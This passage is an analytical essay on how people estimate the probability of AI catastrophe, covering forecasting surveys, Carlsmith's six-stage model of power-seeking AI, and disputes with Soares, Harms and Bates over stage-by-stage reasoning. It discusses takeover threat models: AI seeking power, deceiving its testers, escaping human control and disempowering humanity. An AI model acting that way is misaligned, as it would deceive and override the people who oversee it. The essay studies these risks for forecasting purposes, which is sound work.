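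The probability a person states may also express an attitude. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had told a podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI. Asked whether this meant a zero chance of extinction, Khan replied that it was more like 15%. If "15%" means "unlikely, but I take it seriously", comparing it with the product of the probabilities of several stages won't tell us much.

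Dependence causes a different difficulty, because an answer that looks like averaging may come from a sensible belief about what the components have in common. If three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and only an AI capable enough to defeat all three could defeat any of them, the chance that all three fail is also 10%.

People may not have a list of components in mind, and giving them one could change their answer. In the experiments on causes of death and kinds of flea, naming the components sometimes raised the total and sometimes lowered it.

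There is some evidence that a person's general outlook influences their estimates of AI risk. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2023) summarised a tournament it ran from June to October 2022, in which participants estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Those who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for the others. The steps that lead to a nuclear war have little in common with those that lead to an AI takeover, so a general sense of how fragile the world is would explain the pattern more easily, although a habit of giving high or low numbers could also produce it.

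A smaller project by the institute gives similar evidence. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes discussions in April and May 2023 between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups also estimated how their views would change if particular events happened by 2030. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that learning whether even the most informative of these events had happened could be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. So disagreement about the near-term steps they discussed explains little of the gap, though the two groups may still have disagreed about later steps.

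The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The concerned group put the risk from a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. If the sceptics had assumed the same 0.1% risk in each lifetime, they should have reached only 1% or 2%. But the second question covered more kinds of disaster, and the sceptics expected the danger to come later, so their higher figure doesn't show that they combined the periods wrongly.

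The errors may also be smaller for real events than for laboratory problems, since Wright and colleagues found that people forecast compound events almost as well as simple ones. But no one can draw on experience of catastrophes caused by advanced AI.

One recent laboratory task comes closer to the problem of surviving several dangers. Elga and colleagues (2025) asked people to divide $100 million among protections against several possible disasters. The aim was to maximise the chance of surviving all of them:

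P(survive all) = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × …

Here s is the chance of surviving a disaster without any spending, a is how much the whole budget would add to that chance, and v is the share of the budget that the person spends on that disaster. Suppose there are two disasters with survival chances of 50% and 90%, and the whole budget would add ten percentage points to either. Spending it all on the more dangerous one makes the chance of surviving both 60% × 90%, or 54%. Spending it all on the safer one makes it 50% × 100%, or 50%. Someone who averages the two chances instead of multiplying them will see no difference, because the average is 75% either way.

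On average, people's choices differed from the best ones. Averaging may explain this, but people may also have wanted a little protection against everything. The researchers also stated all the probabilities, so the result doesn't show how people would judge AI risk without them.

### What surveys of AI risk have measured

The 2022 tournament is the most detailed source of such estimates. It compared experts on particular risks with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over short periods. At the end, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion and a reward for persuasive arguments did little to change either group's views.

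The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose answers depended heavily on how it asked the question. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was at first 2%, between the figures for superforecasters and experts. The institute then asked the same people again, but showed them the probabilities of some familiar events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

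By comparison, the largest average error in Fischhoff's spinner experiment was about 40-fold. An effect of this size could easily mask any effect of picturing the catastrophe as a chain or as a set of alternatives.

The lower figures aren't necessarily better. Many of the examples had very low probabilities, and people may have anchored on them. When the institute removed the lowest-probability examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger suggested that they may just have meant that the risk is very low.

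The new survey also changed both the examples and the form of the answer at once. In comments on the institute's announcement, readers proposed separating the two effects by showing some people rare events as percentages and others common events as odds. One pointed out that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low while a 1-in-1,000 chance sounds high, although the two are equal.

We also don't know how strongly the effect applies to people who have thought about AI risk for longer. By the time of the 2024 interview, the Forecasting Research Institute hadn't tried the new format on experts or superforecasters. An employee commenting on its announcement expected the format to affect them less, because most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even a thousandfold drop would be much smaller than the public's and would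 still transform the estimates. The tournament had also given participants a list of earlier forecasts of AI risk, which could have anchored their estimates.

The questions in other surveys aren't comparable with the tournament's. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median of 70% for extinction or severe disempowerment after the talk, but the question assumed that AI development would be unimpeded. Someone who answers 70% and thinks there is a 30% chance of unimpeded development has accounted for only 21 percentage points of overall risk. People who choose to attend such a talk may also be more worried than most.

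### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured whether people overestimate chains or underestimate alternatives when they judge AI risk. To do so, researchers would have to ask the same people for an overall probability and for the conditional probability of each component, then compare the two.

The tournament came close to this for extinction in general, which could happen in any of several ways. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war, 0.01% from engineered pathogens and 1% from all causes. The first three figures add up to less than half the total, so there is no sign that people judged the total too low compared with its parts.

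However, the total also covers other causes, and medians don't add up the way one person's estimates should. If three people each give 1% to a different cause and nothing to the rest, the median for every cause is zero, but the median total is 1%. Comparing each participant's own figures would avoid that problem.

The closest evidence on AI itself comes from superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's model in 2023. Their overall estimate was 1%, while multiplying the group's median for each of the six conditions gives 0.2%. We would expect a gap in this direction if people overestimate chains of events, but the product again combines medians from different people. The Forecasting Research Institute's work on "conditional trees", from May 2022 to October 2023, also linked AI risk to earlier events, but its purpose was to find informative questions to forecast.

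A better experiment would randomly assign people to different descriptions of the same danger. Some would judge the chance that every safeguard fails, and others the chance that at least one holds. Two other groups would judge the chance that at least one of several routes leads to catastrophe, or the chance that humanity avoids them all. Everyone would then estimate the probability of each component, and of the catastrophe happening in a way the description left out. If people's overall estimates differed from those implied by their component estimates, their judgements would be inconsistent, but researchers would still need other evidence to tell which estimate was closer to the truth.

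## Published AI risk estimates built from stages

Some forecasters have published stage-by-stage estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which let readers see where the total comes from and dispute each number. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known of these in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. An existential catastrophe is an event, such as extinction, that drastically worsens the futures open to humanity.

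### Carlsmith's six stages

The estimate concerns what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they understand what they could do with power over people.

| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages | Running total |
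|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
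| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the overall estimate most. At stage 3, Carlsmith thought that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before anyone used a system, and that an AI would deceive its testers only under fairly specific conditions. At stage 5, he reasoned that $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control, and that the world might respond in time.

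Carlsmith treated these numbers as tentative. Low and high values for the stages gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's own best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood. Small changes to the stages change the total a lot. Raising every stage by ten percentage points (and the last to 100%) gives a total of 12.7%, and lowering every stage by ten points gives 1.6%.

### What has changed since 2021

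In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his estimate from 5% to above 10%, without giving new figures for the stages.

Events up to late 2026 bear mainly on the first two stages. Companies now sell AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks, and they spend heavily on making them more capable. Both stages therefore look much more likely than they did in 2021, although it is still debatable whether any current system fully has all three properties. If we keep Carlsmith's other figures, the total is 7.9% with the first stage treated as certain and 9.9% with the first two treated as certain. Even the higher figure is just short of 10%, so the 2022 revision probably also reflected greater worry about the later stages, or about scenarios that the stages leave out.

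Updating in this way works only if the later figures were truly conditional on the earlier stages. Even then, we learn more than just that a stage has happened. One reason Carlsmith gave for optimism at stage 3 was that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. If APS systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time, and the 40% should go up. Experience with real systems could also lower it if they prove easier to control than Carlsmith expected.

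The 80% at stage 2 is Carlsmith's probability that there would be strong incentives to build systems with all three properties. The other 20% mainly covered the possibility that specialised systems without those properties would do the same work. In one online discussion, a critic took the 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build AI agents, which would make it look absurdly low today. Another participant objected that Carlsmith's claim was narrower, and the critic accepted the correction.

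Carlsmith defined "incentive" broadly, however. If people want tables and carpenters can make only flammable ones, Carlsmith would say there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones.

The participant who corrected the critic personally put the stage at 90% or 95%. A third person thought even 90% was too low and offered to bet on it, suggesting that spending of more than $1 billion a year should count as a strong incentive. The reply was that today's spending doesn't settle the question, because a different kind of AI might be more competitive by the time companies can build full APS systems. That is a fair reading of a conditional stage, but the disagreement has little effect on Carlsmith's total, which rises only from 5.1% to 6.1% if the 80% is raised to 95%.

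### Where errors could enter

Carlsmith multiplied the six numbers, so the tendency to overestimate chains of events can't have distorted that step. It could still have distorted the numbers themselves, because most of the stages are compound events that Carlsmith judged without dividing them further. The table shows whether the errors found in laboratory studies would raise or lower each figure if they occurred.

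| Stage | Compound event inside it | Laboratory error would make the figure | Other possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | A chain: all three properties at an acceptable cost | Too high | Misjudging the speed of AI progress |
| 2. Incentives | Alternatives: the properties are useful, or the available methods tend to produce them | Too low | Unclear meaning of "strong" |
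| 3. Hard to make safe | A chain: safe systems are hard to build, and unsafe ones look attractive | Too high | Assuming too much time for research |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | Alternatives: any of many systems, used by any of many organisations | Too low | Failing to imagine a world in which stage 3 is true |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | A chain: every attempt to regain control fails | Too high | Treating stages 4 and 5 as less related than they are |
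| 6. Existential catastrophe | None that is obvious | No clear effect | A mistaken view of what makes a future good |

These effects partly cancel out, and we don't know how large any of them is. They also depend on how Carlsmith thought about each stage. Someone who pictures several separate ways for AI to take over at stage 5 is judging a set of alternatives and might set the probability too low.

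The noise explanation makes a more definite prediction, which is that people's estimates are pulled towards 50%. Correcting for a 10% error rate changes 65% to 69%, 80% to 88%, 40% to 38%, and 95% to 100%. The overall estimate rises only to 5.8%. Noise has little effect here because Carlsmith's figures lie on both sides of 50% and most are not extreme.

Errors in the same direction at every stage would matter far more. A forecaster who is reluctant to sound alarmist might set all six estimates too low, and one who wants to be on the safe side might set them all too high.

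### Do six stages make the risk look too small?

Carlsmith discussed the multiple-stage fallacy and accepted that all three of its faults might affect the estimate. The stages leave out some routes. For instance, a laboratory might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore described the product as a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the six stages.

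But Carlsmith didn't think estimators should stop using stages. Judging the conclusion directly can hide how many things it requires, and a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

As a check, Carlsmith also wrote a three-stage version, with a 65% chance that APS systems become possible, a 35% chance that safe ones are much harder to build, and a 20% chance that unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%. The shorter version covers every scenario in the longer one and some others, so its total should be at least as high as the longer version's 5.1%. Carlsmith rounded both to 5% and considered such small differences noise. We can learn little from the close match, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in terms of the six stages and had tried to keep the versions consistent.

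Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will give each stage a probability of about 50%. Multiplying six such stages gives 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method. Carlsmith's replies are included in the same document.

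That is weak evidence of a bias. Carlsmith gave a separate reason for each figure, and a forecaster who judged every stage perfectly could also end up between 1.6% and 12.5%. Soares's answers show that the method doesn't necessarily produce a low total.

| Stage | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
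| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 1.5 |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| All six | 5.1% | 69% | 13 |

Soares got 77% from the three-stage version and took the eight-point gap as a sign of having fallen slightly for the fallacy too. Soares's actual estimate was higher than either figure, partly because it included scenarios outside the stages.

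Most of the disagreement comes from stages 3 and 5, which together account for a factor of more than five. At stage 3, Soares compared hoping that AI will be easy to make safe to hoping a program will have no bugs. Soares also expected that developers under pressure would use systems that looked dangerous, so an unsafe system wouldn't need to look very attractive for them to use it. Carlsmith expected researchers to spend years working with increasingly capable systems and learning from real failures.

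On stage 5, Soares thought that an AI able to cause $1 trillion of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so a smaller disaster was unlikely to come first as a warning. Even if one did, Soares expected society to waste the warning. Soares estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic did about $10 trillion of damage, and governments still hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, Carlsmith could imagine bans on research and threats to bomb large computing centres.

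Carlsmith accepted part of the argument about warnings, and was considering a higher figure for stage 5 because the two kinds of disaster might occur together more often than the original estimate implied. This change would correct one conditional probability without requiring anyone to abandon the stages.

### Is survival the chain?

Carlsmith had also restated the argument in terms of survival. Humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if APS systems remain impossible, or nobody has much reason to build them, or safe ones aren't much harder to build, and so on, which gives about a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares replied that this is the same calculation restated, so it doesn't answer the objection.

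Soares thought forecasters should also try treating survival as the outcome that depends on a chain of conditions. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of getting all three is 22.5%.

Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but questioned whether survival requires all three conditions. For instance, a mediocre research culture might still solve an easy problem. If humanity has a 20% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 38%.

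Carlsmith thinks that arguments differ in how many separate things they require, and that a good breakdown should reflect this. For example, a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you does require several separate events. If several stages share a common cause, Carlsmith would make that cause its own stage. Silver's forecast, for instance, might have included a stage for whether Trump was a very effective campaigner.

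Soares set out the case for treating survival as a chain more fully in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%, because many things have to go right:

- A leading organisation needs a workable plan for using AGI to prevent a catastrophe, and enough time to carry it out.
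- Researchers need to notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it.
- Managers need to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and keep the technology from leaking.

Soares anticipated the objection that these requirements are related, so multiplying their probabilities makes survival look too unlikely. Soares agreed, but thought that the main thing the requirements share is humanity's general competence, and was pessimistic about that. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity proves highly competent, which would give it an 80% chance of meeting every requirement, and that it fails otherwise. The chance of survival is then 8%, and dividing the requirements into smaller ones can't lower it.

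The argument therefore depends more on a judgement about competence than on the length of the list. Soares also conceded that some requirements can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation.

A commenter called titotal pointed out that the post skips a stage by assuming that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which titotal thought quite unlikely. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low standard to beat. In the board game Go, only about a year passed between the first time an AI defeated a professional and the last time a professional defeated the best AI. That supports the claim that AI can overtake people quickly at a task, but winning a board game is much simpler than defeating humanity. If an early rogue AI had a 50% chance of defeating humanity, a 90% chance of losing control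 of one would mean a 45% chance of ruin.

### The dispute over 2.6%

A more recent dispute began when a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. The blogger gave five ways humanity could avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want.

| How humanity avoids catastrophe | Chance, if nothing earlier has worked | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
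|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better safety methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog called a 2.6% risk "totally fucking insane" and wanted the world to do much more about it. Both sides therefore think the danger is far too large, but they disagree about its size.

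Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the estimate suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had expected this objection and answered that each figure assumed everything before it had failed. The blogger added that people can also go wrong by forgetting to multiply the probabilities, and that a story with several controversial steps deserves some scepticism.

Harms accepted that reasoning in stages can be useful, but doubted that the figures were as conditional as Bentham's Bulldog believed. The third figure is conditional on ordinary training having failed to make AI safe. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism at that stage included using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to shape what the AI wants, and training it in many environments. Harms thought these were largely the same methods that were supposed to have failed.

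This is the most persuasive objection, because Bentham's Bulldog appears to have counted some evidence twice. If the chance of finding better methods falls from 70% to 40% once ordinary training has failed, the total doubles to 5.2%. If the chance of a successful shutdown also falls from 60% to 40%, the total is 7.8%.

Harms later added a correction after another reader suggested that Bentham's Bulldog had used the name of one training method to mean ordinary safety methods in general. Harms admitted that, if so, much of the criticism of the second figure might fail. But the concern about double counting would become stronger, because a broader second stage leaves fewer untried methods for the third.

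Harms also objected to taking an "outside view" of each step, which means relying on general experience instead of the details. Someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 might guess that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence that year. The same guess for each of 100 years would imply a 63% chance of catastrophe. Repeating a vague guess this way makes the danger look too large, so the example illustrates the risk of estimating stages carelessly but doesn't show that Bentham's Bulldog's total is too low.

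Finally, Harms listed routes that the five stages leave out. People might use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, one rogue AI might cause a disaster even if most are safe, or humans might gradually lose power to AI systems that outcompete them. Bentham's Bulldog had already estimated the first risk separately, at about 8%. Adding that to the 2.6% from the five stages gives roughly 10%, so some of the gap between the 2.6% and other people's figures exists because they cover different risks.

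### Minimum figures and lists of scenarios

Other arguments use stages or routes without trying to produce a best estimate. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* is aimed at people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing, and it uses deliberately low figures, such as at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. If each figure in such an argument is a true minimum, given the earlier stages, their product is also a minimum. A small product may justify some concern, but we shouldn't compare it with Carlsmith's 5% as though both were forecasts.

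*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers different ways AI could have turned out badly by 2030, partly because a measure that prevents one may make another worse. For example, restricting access to the most powerful models could reduce misuse but also help a few people concentrate power.

This creates a problem for forecasters who add up the risks from different routes. Suppose misuse has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if access is open, a concentration of power has a 10% chance if access is restricted, and neither is a danger otherwise. The total risk is 10% under either policy. A forecaster who adds the two figures gets 20%, which is too high because each figure assumes a different policy.

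### How much does the spread of estimates matter?

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that forecasters should give at least as much attention to the range of plausible figures for each stage as to the central figure. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each stage in a version of Carlsmith's model. The questions assumed that somebody builds AGI and covered only catastrophes in which it escapes human control.

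Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each time picking one answer at random for every stage and multiplying them. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the simulations and at least 50% in about 5% of them. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. Bates adapted this method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

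Many results are low because a high probability at one stage can't make up for a very low one at another. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth stage at 100% leaves that result unchanged. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but that if we don't, it may be much higher than people expect. Finding out which kind of world we are in would therefore be valuable.

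However, the 1.6% is a geometric mean, not the overall chance of catastrophe. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 20% risk or one with a 0.2% risk. The geometric mean is 2%, but the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 10.1%. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the EA Forum version, one reader asked whether a geometric mean over possible worlds meant anything as a probability. Another replied that a geometric mean of odds is often a good way to combine forecasts from equally well-informed people. That may be true of forecasts, but Bates presented the simulations as worlds we might live in, and for those the ordinary average is the right one. Bates put that average at perhaps 15% and didn't want readers to rely too heavily on the 1.6%.

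The simulations also treat the stages as unrelated, and Bates warned that the method is "incredibly brittle" when they aren't. If one person gives all six stages 90% and another gives them all 30%, their totals are 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average total of only 4.7%, because most of the mixtures combine high answers from one person with low answers from the other. Real forecasters show signs of tending to give high or low answers across stages. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's estimate, 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of stages were positive, although there were too few reviewers to put much weight on this.

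Bates's respondents, like Carlsmith and Soares, disagreed about whether people could regain control. The 14 self-described experts put the chance that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity at 76% on average, compared with 57% for the whole group. The experts' answers for the other stages were much closer to the whole group's.

Bates's survey allows an informal version of the comparison missing from research on unaided judgements of AI risk, because the same people also estimated the overall risk directly. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the average answers for the stages. For the experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. We would expect a gap in this direction if people overestimate chains, or if caution at each stage makes the product too low. But the gap could also come from multiplying averages, which lowered the result from 27%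 to 4.7% in the example of the two forecasters. To rule that out, Bates would have to multiply each person's answers separately and compare the result with that person's direct estimate.
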